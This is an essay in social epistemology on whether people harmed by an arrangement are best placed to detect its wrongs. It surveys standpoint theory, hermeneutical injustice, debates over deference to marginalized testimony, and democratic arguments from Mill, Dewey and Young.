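# Are the people harmed by an arrangement the best detectors of its wrongs?

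## What the claim says and where it comes from

Standpoint theory is a family of views about knowledge on which people harmed by a social arrangement are often well placed to understand what is wrong with it. One of its early examples is the wage contract. To the employer, and in law, the contract is a free bargain between equals, in which one party sells labour and the other pays the going price. Nineteenth-century factory workers signed such contracts but objected to them because of the hours, pay and discipline in the factory.

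Democratic theorists similarly argue that a government will overlook some of its own mistakes if it does not hear from the people its decisions affect. Both groups hope to catch moral errors, meaning beliefs or practices that a society accepts as right, or at least as not wrong, but that are in fact wrong.

Catching such an error can involve up to three tasks. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, diagnosis is saying what is wrong and why, and remedy is knowing what would put it right. These tasks were separate in the case of the wage contract, where workers complained for decades before anyone had a worked-out theory of their complaint. Nancy Hartsock, an American political theorist, remarked in *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983) that a long political struggle came before Marx's account of surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond what their employer pays them. Economists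 have since largely abandoned the theory of value on which Marx based that account, and most also reject his remedy, a classless society. Someone who rejects both the theory and the remedy can still think that the workers were right to object.

The claim that affected people best detect an arrangement's wrongs is strongest for detection itself, which requires little more than living under the arrangement. Diagnosing the causes usually requires information from elsewhere. The philosopher Uma Narayan argues that oppressed people know the daily workings of their oppression in detail, but are often denied the schooling that would teach them the history and theory needed to explain its origins. Alison Wylie takes up this argument in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) with the example of a worker in a Mexican export factory, who knows exactly how managers squeeze more output from a shift but may have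 no way of knowing why the factory moved there from West Virginia or when it will leave for Indonesia. Briana Toole gives a medical parallel in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (2023). A patient and a doctor read the same file, which lists anxiety, a fast pulse and a flushed face. The patient thinks of panic attacks, while the doctor infers high blood pressure.

Detecting a wrong and knowing its remedy are not always separate. Toole also asks who is better placed to say how to make a city block accessible, a contractor without disabilities or someone who has to cross it in a wheelchair. The wheelchair user plausibly knows a good part of the remedy too. This advantage seems limited to what they experience daily, which includes the kerb but not the city's budget.

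### From the proletariat to the feminist standpoint

Sandra Harding's *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) traces the claim's usual ancestry from Hegel's reflections on how the relation of master and slave looks from the slave's life, through Marx and Engels, to the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács. Early in "The Standpoint of the Proletariat", a section of *History & Class Consciousness* (1923), Lukács quotes Marx on the difference between owners and workers. Both classes are estranged, Marx wrote, but the owners are at home in this condition and take it for their own power, while the workers feel it destroying them. Lukács added that both classes face the same immediate facts but use different concepts to make sense of them. The workers' position therefore causes their discomfort without supplying an understanding of it.

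Lukács used "class consciousness" to mean an awareness of the working class's historical role, not what workers think individually or as a mass, as a passage cited in Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege* (1999) shows. On that definition, a theorist could work out the standpoint of the proletariat without consulting any workers.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* says that feminist versions appeared in the 1970s, first among Marxist feminists in several social sciences. Hartsock's essay gave the idea its most systematic form. She took from Marx the principle that one of two opposed social positions allows a truer view of the whole, and applied it to the division of labour between the sexes. Marx had followed the worker from the labour market into the factory, where the free bargain between worker and employer looked different.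 Hartsock followed the worker home and described a woman walking behind him with the shopping and the baby, whom Marx's account of the contract had left out. She noted that women had to struggle even to have unpaid housework recognised as work, when custom treated it as an act of love.

Two parts of Hartsock's argument explain why victims may fail to see the wrong. She held that a ruling group's outlook limits what its members can understand, but that nobody can dismiss that outlook as simply false, because the group has the power to arrange life according to it. Workers really do sell their labour on a market, so they have good reason to think in market terms. Oppressed people therefore have to achieve a different view through analysis and political struggle. Other parts of the essay have held up less well. Hartsock relied on a psychoanalytic theory of how boys and girls form a sense of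 self, which drew the sharpest criticism. She also set aside differences of race and class among women, with some reluctance, to find what their lives had in common.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins started from one of those differences. She described Black women who worked as domestic servants in white American households as "outsiders within", because they saw their employers' private lives at close range while belonging to a community that understood the world quite differently. Wylie uses Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam* to show how this position could produce knowledge. Blanche, a housekeeper, hears what the family says because they think she is too stupid to follow. She checks what she hears with other servants, and she has learned to read her employers' moods well because her living depends on it. She solves the murder before the authorities do. A novel isn't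 evidence that this happens often, but this one separates the possible sources of an advantage (access, a network for comparing notes, practice, no stake in the official story), each of which researchers can look for in real settings.

### Four theses

Emily Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, sorts what standpoint theorists hold into four theses, and notes that not every theorist accepts all of them. In plain words they are these:

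- Situated knowledge: what people know is partial, and it reflects their place in society, including their history, their values and the concepts they have to think with.
- Inversion: people whom society pushes to its margins are in some important respects better placed to know than people nearer the centre, which reverses the usual ranking of who is credible.
- Achievement: living under an unjust arrangement does not by itself bring a better understanding of it. That takes work.
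- The methodological imperative: at least some inquiry should start from the lives of marginalized people, because those lives lead researchers to more accurate accounts of society.

The situated knowledge thesis is close to common sense and applies to bankers as much as to cleaners. The inversion thesis is more controversial, and theorists defend it on different grounds. Some argue that marginalized people have better evidence about how they fare, some that they have more reason to look for that evidence, and some that they develop concepts together that other people lack.

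The methodological imperative is mostly Harding's, and she defends it by appeal to scientific method. When different teams repeat an experiment, differences in the researchers' values tend to produce differences in the results, so the teams can detect and remove the influence of those values. An assumption that all the researchers share produces no such differences. Harding argues that to find it, one has to start from lives that it fits badly. She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for bodies and the places where bodies live, and the better they do it, the less it is noticed as work by the men it frees for other work. A sociologist who starts from the men's daily lives sees this arrangement as natural, while one who starts from the women's asks why the work falls to women and what consequences this has for the economy and the state.

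Harding argues that marginalized lives supply the problems to investigate but "not the solutions", which may be found in the offices where other people make policy. This fits the distinction between detection and diagnosis rather well. It also means that anyone can use the method. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave, and that Marx, Engels and Lukács were not factory workers.

### Social position and standpoint

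Everyone has a social position, a place in relations of power such as class, race, sex or disability. A standpoint is a critical understanding of how an oppressive arrangement works, which people reach by reflection, usually together. Toole illustrates the difference with a woman who notices sexism because it happens to her, and who may or may not go on to see how it affects her treatment at work and how much weight colleagues give her word. People typically move from a position to a standpoint through consciousness-raising, in which they meet, compare experiences, find the pattern in them and often name it. Toole compares this to professional training. Someone who has learned the word "colorism", for prejudice in favour of lighter skin, can see it in a row of magazine covers showing actresses when others don't.

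The comparison with medicine has a weakness, which Toole partly concedes when she says that it is difficult to specify what a standpoint is and who has achieved one. Medicine uses examinations to test whether someone has the relevant expertise. If the only sign that a woman has achieved a feminist standpoint is that she agrees with feminist conclusions, a theorist can discount any woman who disagrees for not having done the work. No observation could then count against the thesis.

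A social position can contribute something even without a standpoint. Wylie describes the women in the first cohorts of archaeologists that were more than a fifth female. They began asking neglected questions about women and gender in the past, and challenged assumptions in nearly every active field of archaeology. Yet almost half the people who attended the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disclaimed any tie to feminism. Wylie's explanation is that the women's mere presence clashed with what the discipline took for granted about the sexes, which made some of them notice those assumptions.

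Nearly all standpoint theorists reject a thesis that critics often attribute to them, that oppressed people automatically know more, or know better, because of who they are. Wylie calls this the automatic privilege thesis. She reports agreement on all sides that a workable standpoint theory must do without it, and doubts that any serious proponent ever held it. Tilton objects that the thesis is implausible on its face, does not explain how disadvantage turns into knowledge, and cannot account for the many people who sincerely believe in the order that keeps them down. Hartsock's essay also gives reason to doubt it, since she held that capitalism organises housework and childrearing so as to wear down the minds of those who do them.

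The rejected thesis does appeal to people outside academic journals. Harding admits that something like it has tempted many feminists and members of other liberation movements. On Persuasion's podcast *The Good Fight*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk described a political version, on which oppressed people in general understand the world better, and injustice especially. A critical post on the blog Love of All Wisdom, *Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026), gives counterexamples: an education in science is a privilege and improves judgment, people who enter government with a list of demands drop some of them once they see the budget, and hungry people think badly. These are fair points against automatic privilege, but the first two concern diagnosis and remedy, so they don't challenge the idea that affected people notice wrongs first. Hunger is a harder case because it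 could dull noticing as well.

### Three strengths of the claim

Even without the assumption of automatic privilege, the claim that people are good detectors of the wrongs done to them comes in different strengths, and evidence for one version need not support another.

The modest form of the claim is that affected people tend to notice wrongs sooner or more often than others do. Tilton's example is a philosophy department in which a woman will probably give a more accurate report of its sexism than a male colleague. More generally, Toole says one person has an advantage over another on a question if she is more likely to be right about it, either because she has more evidence or because she handles the evidence better. The modest claim is about averages, and others could catch up. We can test it by counting, but we have to count false alarms as well as hits, since a person who objected to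 everything would never miss a wrong.

A stronger form of the claim is that affected people can know something that others cannot know at all. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, defend it by arguing that some knowledge of oppression consists in feeling, while Toole holds that anyone who does the work can achieve a standpoint. This disagreement matters for deference, which means accepting people's judgment because of who they are, without weighing their reasons. If outsiders cannot know some of what affected people know, they have little choice but to defer on that part. If they can know all of it, the argument from knowledge alone may support only the advice in *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a philosophy blog post from Cardiff University, to seek out evidence from oppressed people and leave open whether moral reasons call for more.

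The remaining form of the claim is that nobody else's estimate of what affected people would say against an arrangement can replace what they actually say. This could be true even if nobody had any private knowledge. An actual objection is evidence of a wrong if it is more likely when the arrangement is wrong than when it is not, whereas an estimate of the objection is based on what the estimator already believes.

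Standpoint theory gives this last form less support than one might expect. Lukács's class consciousness need not match what actual workers think, and researchers can use Harding's method without having lived the lives they start from, though they must learn about those lives from some source. Harding also insists that the resulting knowledge should be for marginalized people, not only for the groups that administer them. Democratic theory gives firmer support, as in John Dewey's remark that the wearer of a shoe knows that it pinches even if the shoemaker knows how to fix it.

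The difference matters in practice when experts or machines take over decisions. Suppose a housing authority stops taking complaints and relies on specialists, or on software trained on old records, to predict what its tenants would object to. If affected people merely tend to notice wrongs sooner, good enough predictions could in time make up the loss. If voiced objections are irreplaceable, the authority has given up information that better forecasts can't restore. Harding's point about shared assumptions suggests that the authority would miss objections to whatever its specialists all take for granted. The specialists would agree with one another, and software trained on their files would probably reproduce their assumptions. A forecaster who had only household records from before women fought to have housework counted as work would have found much about love and duty, and little sign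 that anyone objected.

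## Arguments that being wronged helps a person see the wrong

Philosophers suggest that being wronged may help people notice the wrong by giving them better evidence, stronger motives, shared concepts, contact with others in the same position, and emotions through which they recognize the wrong. All of these may apply to the same person. Philosophers disagree mostly about whether anyone else could become equally good at noticing these wrongs.

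### Experience and motive

People see more of the mistreatment aimed at them than bystanders do. The philosopher Quill Kukla, whose examples Tilton discusses, points out that women see more sexism, and people of colour more racism, partly because they are its targets and partly because bigots tend to hide it from everyone else. An honest, attentive man could work in an office for ten years without witnessing the kind of incident a female colleague experiences every month.

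Some of what outsiders see misleads them. Tilton cites a Black American folk poem, quoted earlier by the philosopher Charles Mills, about having one mind for white people to see and another of one's own. Patricia Hill Collins noted that Black people sometimes act out a stereotype to avoid attention. An employer who thinks his servants are content may be judging by a manner they put on for him.

Tilton adds that a demeaning role tends to fit a person badly. Society presses men into masculinity as well as women into femininity, but people are more likely to feel the pressure when the role humiliates them, and so to suspect that the role is a custom and not a fact of nature. Likewise, a Black woman who keeps encountering the degrading stereotype of the welfare recipient can see that it doesn't match her or the women she knows, which gives her a reason to doubt the rest of the official account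 of her society.

Tilton finds Kukla's examples unsatisfying because they show oppressed people knowing about oppression only in the way a mechanic knows about cars. That is a problem for someone who wants marginalization to have a special philosophical significance. It is much less of a problem for the claim that being wronged helps a person detect the wrong, since a mechanic is a good person to ask whether something is wrong with a car.

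People harmed by an arrangement also have more reason to examine its justification. *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, by Tilton and Toole, recounts Nancy Hartsock's argument that men more easily accept the idea of a natural sexual order because it benefits them. Mills went further, arguing that white people have often "needed not to know" about racial injustice and have worked to maintain habits of thought that protect them from finding out.

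Motive is a less reliable guide than evidence, however. Someone with a grievance will look harder for wrongs and will probably find more of the real ones, but she may also see wrongs that aren't there. Philosophical argument can't show whether the increase in real findings is larger than the increase in false ones.

### Carmita Wood's missing word

Carmita Wood was an administrator at Cornell University, where an eminent scientist harassed her. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello 2025) quotes her story from Susan Brownmiller's history of the women's movement. The scientist would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, and on the night of the laboratory's Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started taking the stairs. She developed chronic back and neck pain, and her right thumb went numb. She asked for a transfer, did not get one,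 and resigned after eight years in the job. When she applied for unemployment insurance, the investigator asked why she had left. Wood was ashamed and did not know how to describe what had happened, so she said that her reasons were personal, and the office refused her claim.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker used the case to explain what she calls hermeneutical injustice, a wrong that people suffer when they lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience. Wood had no concept of sexual harassment. Vanello explains how comparing experiences can produce such a concept, following an account that Fricker shares with the philosophers David Wiggins and Philip Pettit. Several people react painfully to something that happens to them, and none can explain the reaction alone. Together they find that the events were alike, as were their reactions, and they settle on a general description of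 the events that shows why the reaction was justified.

Contact with others matters because a woman on her own can blame an incident on one man's character or on something she did. Women from a dozen workplaces who compare their experiences will find that harder. They can also persuade one another of something false, and how often this happens depends on who listens to whom, which some theorists have studied with network models.

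The people who were harmed may have had to produce the concept, but once it exists, anyone can learn to use it. Vanello imagines a bus passenger who has never been sexually harassed but who sees a man rubbing himself against a woman and at once recognises it as harassment.

Wood had in some sense detected the wrong before anyone gave her a word for it. She changed her route through the building, asked to move and finally left. But the authorities received only a resignation for personal reasons, which would have given an official no reason to suspect anything. Her case suggests that affected people can sense a wrong well before they can state an objection that others can act on.

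It is less clear that the missing concept stopped Wood from telling the claims investigator what had happened. Brownmiller says that Wood was ashamed and embarrassed, and a person can know what a man did to her and still be too ashamed to tell an investigator. If that was her situation, a safe way to complain might have helped her more than a new term. This one case, which Fricker chose because it illustrates her theory, cannot show which explanation is right.

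### Emotion as a way of registering wrongs

Wood reacted before she could say what was wrong, and some philosophers think that emotions often work this way. Uma Narayan wrote in 1988, in a passage Vanello quotes, that the advantage of oppressed people has much to do with knowledge that consists partly in their emotional responses to oppression. Walter and Mossner develop the idea using what the philosopher Alison Jaggar called outlaw emotions, feelings that clash with what a person thinks she ought to feel. For example, a woman who grew up believing that sexist compliments are flattering may still feel uneasy when she receives one. If she attends to the unease, she may start to ask what was wrong with the remark. This explanation has an advantage over the others because it could apply to people who have come to accept the justification for their own treatment.

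Emotions can also mislead. Walter and Mossner give the example of committed white supremacists who feel ridiculed and excluded because other people reject their views on racial integration. Their feelings may be sincere, but they are not being oppressed, because others have good reasons to reject those views. Vanello makes the related point that people typically stop being angry about a remark once they learn it was not offensive. An emotion therefore gives someone a reason to look closely at an event, but whether the emotion was justified depends on the features of the event.

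Walter and Mossner think emotions do more than make it easier for oppressed people to learn things that others could work out by reasoning. They believe emotions also give oppressed people a way of thinking about their oppression that others can't reproduce from descriptions. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Goldie, in which someone judges from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous. Then he slips, hears the ice crack, and thinks of the danger with fear. Goldie held that he now thinks about the same danger in a new way.

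The best evidence for these arguments comes from Julia Serano's account of her gender transition. Before it, she knew in what she calls an "anemic" sense that women face discrimination. Afterwards she met the fury in some men's voices and faces directly. She also reports that she used to think men who harassed women were crudely expressing sexual interest. This detail is especially telling because her experience corrected a mistaken belief about what the men were doing, as well as adding feeling to something she already believed. It is unclear whether she could have corrected the mistake by listening to women.

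### Whether others could catch up

Lidal Dror argued in a 2023 article that oppressed people have an advantage, but only a contingent one. They tend to have more relevant evidence and more motivation, but other people can acquire both by reading, doing research, joining picket lines, volunteering with organisations that help vulnerable women or campaigning for racial justice. In his view, oppression is wrong mostly because of how people are treated, for instance unequally or with their freedom restricted. These are facts about social relations that anyone can study, and they hold however anyone feels about them. Knowing how oppression feels therefore does not generally put a person in a better position to know how it works.

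Dror supported the argument with a thought experiment. The philosopher Frank Jackson had imagined Mary, a scientist who knows everything science can teach about colour vision but has never seen red, and thought that she would learn something when she first saw it. Dror imagined Jane, a white expert on the Black civil rights movement who knows practically everything about the oppression of Black Americans that a person can know without being Black. He agreed that Jane does not know how it feels to be oppressed as a Black person, but denied that she therefore understands how racism works any less well than a Black person who is otherwise her equal.

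Dror allowed one exception, which is that oppressed people know before anyone else whether a particular experience hurts them. He treated this advantage as temporary, because once they say that they feel hurt or excluded, everyone can use their report as evidence. He was mainly asking who understands how oppression works, and he answered that social scientists and historians are best placed to do so. The exception matters more for detecting wrongs than for that question of diagnosis, because the first sign that something is wrong with an arrangement is often just that it hurts someone.

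In Dror's example, Jane learns about Black people's suffering from their autobiographies, stories and letters. Walter and Mossner observe that if Black people stopped sharing what they know, Jane could neither work out the rest by thinking nor experience it herself. They conclude that the advantage holds in principle. That seems too strong, since Jane might fully understand whatever people tell her and still depend on them to tell her. But her dependence is enough to support the claim that nobody else's estimate of an objection can replace the objection itself, and that claim is compatible with Dror's view of who can understand oppression.

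Walter and Mossner also dispute the idea that the relevant facts are independent of feeling. The same touch or remark may be harassment or flirtation, depending on how the person on the receiving end experiences it, and European Union law counts sexual behaviour as harassment only if it is intimidating, degrading, offensive or the like. They think an outsider can at best assemble a checklist. An outsider who has learned that groping, catcalling and standing too close are forms of harassment has a checklist that doesn't cover a man telling a woman she should smile more often. It also doesn't cover a senior woman at a team lunch who touches a junior colleague's arm and remarks that with lips like hers she could get away with anything. However long the checklist becomes, there will be other cases it doesn't cover.

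This plausibly explains why affected people are quicker and more sensitive, but it does not show that outsiders can never learn the pattern. People learn many patterns from examples without a list of rules. Walter and Mossner also concede that marginalized people can disagree about whether a particular interaction was a microaggression, meaning a small everyday slight that expresses prejudice. A useful test would give affected people and well-informed outsiders the same unfamiliar cases and compare their answers. The answers would be hard to mark, though, because if the judgment of affected people decides which answers are right, outsiders could never do better than them.

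### Vanello's narrower claim

Vanello accepts most of what Dror says. He concedes that people who have not suffered a wrong can justify beliefs about it, recognise subtle instances of it, spot it in new settings and draw good inferences. He says he is not arguing for the superiority of people who have suffered the wrong, but he claims that they can have one kind of understanding that nobody else can have in the same way.

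Someone who has suffered a serious wrong has to fit it into the story of her life. Wood had to come to see herself as a woman who had been sexually harassed, and Vanello supposes that this was painful apart from the pain of the harassment itself. He argues that inflicting this later pain is part of what makes sexual harassment wrong. If so, a person who knows what the pain is like understands part of the wrong itself, not only a fact about her own mind. People who have not been through it can approach this understanding by listening and imagining, but they do not fully reach it.

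Vanello illustrates the point with the Holocaust. Historians explain things that a survivor may not know, such as how widespread antisemitism in Europe prepared the way for it. Yet people would not accept a historian's account as a substitute for a survivor's testimony. Vanello thinks this is because only the survivor can express what it means to live a life marked by the camps. He doesn't think suffering is enough, though, and he quotes the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who held that survivors are equally qualified to attest to their suffering but far from equally able to explain it.

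A critic could agree that the pain is part of the wrong but add that outsiders can know this too, as readers of the article do once they have finished it. These readers still lack acquaintance with the pain. It is hard to say how much acquaintance would add to their understanding of why the act was wrong, though it might well help them judge how serious it was.

The argument gives less support than one might expect to the idea that victims are good detectors, because the understanding it describes comes from reflecting on an event that has already hurt them, often long afterwards. Vanello objects to treating people as "mere reliable detectors", like smoke alarms, and he thinks Dror's concession about hurt risks doing so. This is a fair warning about the language of detection, because affected people can also give reasons. But a listener can attend to both a person's hurt and their reasons,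 and sometimes, as with Wood, the hurt comes years before the reasons.

### Does privilege doom people to ignorance?

A more sweeping view holds that socially dominant people cannot escape their ignorance of other people's oppression. Tilton sets out the argument for it so that she can reject it. In slightly simplified form it runs:

- Only members of a marginalized group can reach that group's standpoint.
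- Anyone without the standpoint will miss important truths about the group's oppression, and has no other way of learning them.
- Therefore people outside the group can never learn those truths.

The premise about membership appeals to theorists who don't want to claim that oppressed people automatically know better. They can say that oppression is necessary but not sufficient for a standpoint. The philosopher Sharon Crasnow says this explicitly, and Collins describes the outlook that grows out of Black women's experiences as unavailable to others. The premise about missing truths expresses the idea that a standpoint is worth the effort to achieve.

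Tilton considers two ways to weaken the premise that outsiders miss some truths. The first is to say that they miss only minor things, such as how it feels to move through a building in a wheelchair, but then it is hard to see why a standpoint should matter so much. The second is to say that outsiders can learn the same truths in another way, but then "standpoint" becomes a label for an understanding anyone can have, used only when the right person has it.

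She therefore keeps that premise but denies that only members of the group can reach the standpoint. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus had already given one reason to deny this. Women's lives differ so much that any woman who theorises about the oppression of women in general has to understand lives quite unlike her own. If she can do that, there is no obvious reason why a man can't.

Tilton's other reason comes from two books from the 1970s. Brownmiller's *Against Our Will* (1975) argued that rape is a means of social control, but it also drew on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape, as the activist and scholar Angela Davis pointed out. Brownmiller was white, and Tilton thinks this helps to explain the error. But being white did not make the error unavoidable, since Gerda Lerner, a white historian, had criticised the same myth three years earlier and connected it with the myth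 of the promiscuous Black woman.

Lerner seems to be a counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. In the passage Tilton quotes, Lerner also says that Black women saw the connection very clearly and were early in the fight against lynching, so she does not present the connection as her own discovery. Tilton allows for this, since she thinks that outsiders are unlikely to begin a standpoint themselves and would have to start from the experiences of the people concerned if they did.

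Walter and Mossner reply that the counterexample does not refute their view, since they hold only that outsiders cannot know everything that insiders know. The philosopher Michael Hannon has objected that this makes their view trivial, because nobody fully grasps another person's perspective. They answer that what outsiders lack is an ability to recognise further cases of oppression, which would not be trivial. If they are right, Lerner could understand the myth well and still overlook things that a Black woman would notice. That would be compatible with most of what Tilton says about how much outsiders can learn.

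Tilton also argues that the view is politically harmful because it gives comfortable people an excuse. She cites Kate Manne's book on misogyny, *Down Girl*, in which Manne says her privileged position keeps her from writing well about women who also face other forms of oppression. Walter and Mossner correctly point out that bad consequences don't make a claim false. They add that people who cannot know everything can still be blamed for not trying to learn what they can.

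### When oppression silences the objection

All these explanations assume that a wronged person will at some point feel that something is wrong. She may not, if her wishes have adjusted to her situation. The social theorist Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used such adaptive preferences to argue against judging people's well-being by their own reports. Someone who has never had much may learn to want little and say she is satisfied. On this view, a severe, long-lasting injustice could produce fewer complaints than a mild, recent one.

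People who adapt to an arrangement are less likely to notice its wrongs, so an arrangement that nobody complains about may still be badly wrong. Adaptation casts less doubt on the complaints people do make, which can still be evidence of a wrong.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who has written about adaptive preferences in international development, replies that people who put up with bad conditions often know the conditions are bad and may be making the best of poor options. A woman who always eats after her husband may know that this is unfair but do it because she depends on his goodwill for her home. People also seldom adapt to everything, and someone who accepts one unfair arrangement may resent another. If Khader is right, an observer should not infer that a person cannot judge her situation just because she goes along with it. It would be better to ask her, and to find out what she would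 choose if she had better alternatives.

So people can have several reasons for not objecting. Some have adapted, some are hiding what they think, as in the folk poem, and some have nothing to object to. Outsiders can't easily tell these apart by watching. Tilton and Toole acknowledge that marginalized people, like anyone else, can develop a false consciousness, but they warn against using this to dismiss those who disagree with progressive opinion. A movement that did so would protect its views from criticism that might be justified. The same caution applies to officials who explain away the contentment or complaints of the people they administer.

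Argument can't settle how often people adapt to arrangements that harm them, and researchers have surveyed disadvantaged people about whether they endorse the system. Even if such adaptation were very common, outsiders would not necessarily be better at detecting the wrongs, because people who benefit from an arrangement adapt to it too, and more comfortably.

### When the speakers are not typical

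The people who get to speak for a group may differ from the rest of it. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò calls a version of this problem elite capture. Tilton and Toole report his argument that calls for deference to marginalized people mostly amplify those already in the room, who tend to be the group's most advantaged members. One of his own experiences illustrates this. Helen, a freelance journalist who is not Black, offered Táíwò, a Black philosophy professor, a story she had been planning to pitch, because she had no idea what it was like to be Black and did not think she was the right person to tell it.

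The problem gets worse as the selection gets stricter. Tilton notes that people who face several kinds of oppression rarely reach universities, and that those who do often gain status and money that set them apart from the people they are supposed to represent. Brownmiller's book can be read as an example of this. She wrote about rape as a woman, for women, and missed something that Black women had been pointing out.

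Elite capture casts more doubt on a group's approval of an arrangement than on its objections. If a privileged member says the arrangement wrongs her, her privilege gives no particular reason to doubt her. If she says it is fine, listeners learn little about how it affects worse-off members. A committee with one representative from each group could therefore detect some real wrongs and still miss those that fall on the poorest members of every group.

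### What a listener should do

James Chamberlain (2024) reports in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* that he and a colleague taught a ten-week philosophy course in a men's prison in south-east England in the summer of 2022. A prisoner he calls Nick told him that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years inside, and that this was a real injustice. Nick gave no further argument, but Chamberlain believed him.

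Many philosophers think it odd to accept a moral judgment on someone else's word. One can take a stranger's word for the time of a train, but an adult who believes that something is unjust ought to be able to say why. Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. Someone who understands can explain the wrong in her own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case.

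Chamberlain agrees that understanding is better than trust, but argues that trust is often the only way to begin. He uses a story by the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and racism but is bad at recognising them. The women he lives with tell him that three of the men in the house are sexist and racist and should leave. If Peter has reason to think that the women judge carefully, he should believe them and back their demand. He is also more likely to understand their reasons if he starts by accepting that they are right. Chamberlain thinks philosophers should likewise start by trusting marginalized people's judgments about their own experience, and then examine everyone's beliefs, including the philosophers' own, in continuing discussion with them.

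Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams hold that people outside a marginalized group have a defeasible obligation to defer to its members about their experience as members. In their example, a non-binary person says it is harmful to mark gender-neutral toilets with mermaids or aliens. They think the listener should accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons.

Tilton and Toole reject habitual deference to marginalized people because they think it assumes that other people could never see the truth for themselves. They accept deferring to climate scientists for lack of time to study the climate, since with enough work the person deferring could reach the same conclusions. They add that habitual deference leaves people unable to explain the judgment to anyone else or to recognise the same harm in another form, and that it puts all the work of getting things right on people who already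 have enough to do. They recommend giving marginalized people's testimony special weight and treating a surprising claim as a reason to find out more.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Tilton and Toole adopt Pearlman and Williams's definition, on which a person who defers stops inquiring, while Chamberlain wants inquiry to start with trust. They would still give different advice in some cases. Suppose Peter has to decide tonight whether to ask three men to leave, and can't yet see what the women see. Chamberlain's advice settles what he should do. Giving the women's view special weight may lead him to the same decision if they have been reliable before, but it leaves him free to conclude otherwise. This approach also deals better with sincere but mistaken complaints, such as those of the white supremacists who feel excluded.

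Neither approach specifies which speakers deserve the trust or the weight. Tuckwell and Yeo advise listeners to look for relevant experience rather than mere group membership. This fits a view that Chamberlain finds in Jones and the philosopher David Borman, that people judge some moral questions well because they have encountered them often, whatever their place in society. Borman concludes that we should defer to anyone whose experience differs from our own. Chamberlain replies that nearly all of Borman's examples concern people who face discrimination, such as Native Americans judging the names of sports teams or people with Down syndrome judging the value of their lives.

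Looking for people with the relevant experience would help with elite capture. Helen would have asked Táíwò whether he had lived through what her story was about, and if he had not, she could have kept looking. But a listener needs to know which experience is relevant. Chamberlain had never considered whether depriving prisoners of particular foods might be unjust, so he would not have looked for someone who had gone years without an egg. He found out because Nick brought it up, in a conversation they had only because both had come to a philosophy class.

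## Democratic arguments for hearing the people affected

Democratic theorists think people should have a regular way to reach those who make decisions about them, rather than relying on chance conversations like Chamberlain's with Nick. In *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, the political scientist Clarissa Rile Hayward (2024) gives a deliberately rough version of the all-affected principle: people should have an equal hand in shaping the collective norms that significantly affect them. Many people accept this simply because it seems fair. An older argument is that governments make mistakes about people they don't hear from.

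### Mill on absent interests

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even well-meaning rulers overlook the views of people who have no share in power. Most British working men could not vote at the time. Mill thought that Parliament had once meant to sacrifice their interests, as when it tried to hold wages down by law, but that its members now made real sacrifices for the poor and, if anything, gave too freely. Yet he complained that hardly any of them ever looked at a question with a working man's eyes. He doubted that a single leading member of either House saw any sense in the strikers' side of a strike. He wrote that anyone who had studied the question knew better, and that members would have had to argue it far less superficially if strikers could have made themselves heard in Parliament.

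Mill concluded that each person is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests. He thought this was true even if people are not universally selfish, because they tend to overlook the interests of anyone who is absent, or see them differently from the person concerned. He thought the workers' view was not generally nearer the truth than the employers', but it was sometimes quite as near, and Parliament ignored it. Even if both groups are wrong equally often, their views are worth comparing if they are wrong about different things.

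Mill used similar reasoning against the common saying that a good despot would be the best ruler, which he called a "radical and most pernicious misconception". He argued that such a ruler would need to be all-seeing as well as good, because he would have to know how his officials were behaving in every district.

Mill's historical evidence is weaker than his argument. He compared the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, and Switzerland, Holland and England with Austria and pre-revolutionary France, and credited freedom with the greater prosperity and lesser injustice of the free states. But these places differed in many other ways. As he acknowledged, the free states also gave freedom to only part of the community, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of hearing from people at the bottom. Later researchers had closer comparisons, including village councils and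 famines.

### Dewey's shoe

The philosopher John Dewey gave the argument its best-known image in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought modern policy was too remote from ordinary lives for public opinion to guide it.

Dewey granted Lippmann that the shoemaker may be the best judge of how to mend a shoe that pinches, and that citizens likewise need not carry out the investigations that policy requires, as long as they can judge how the results bear on their common concerns. But experts depend on hearing from the people they serve. Dewey thought that experts who lost contact with ordinary people would become a class with its own interests, and that government by experts would be an oligarchy if the masses could not tell the experts what they needed.

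The image of the pinching shoe makes detection look easier than it often is. People can tell which shoe pinches, but someone whose wages fall may have no idea why. Dewey defined a public as the people whom other people's dealings affect indirectly, and he thought the publics of his day had trouble recognising themselves because those effects were so widespread and tangled. Citizens also usually can't go elsewhere, as a shoemaker's customer can.

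### Young on difference as a resource

The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in "Social Difference as a Political Resource," from *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), that when some groups have more wealth and authority than others, they also have more say over what counts as the common good. Their view of an issue can pass for knowledge because nobody with reason to see it differently is in a position to challenge it. Young was replying to critics of movements such as feminism and anti-racism. One of them, Jean Elshtain, held that citizens should set aside their group grievances and look for the common good, because otherwise politics becomes a fight that one group wins and another loses.

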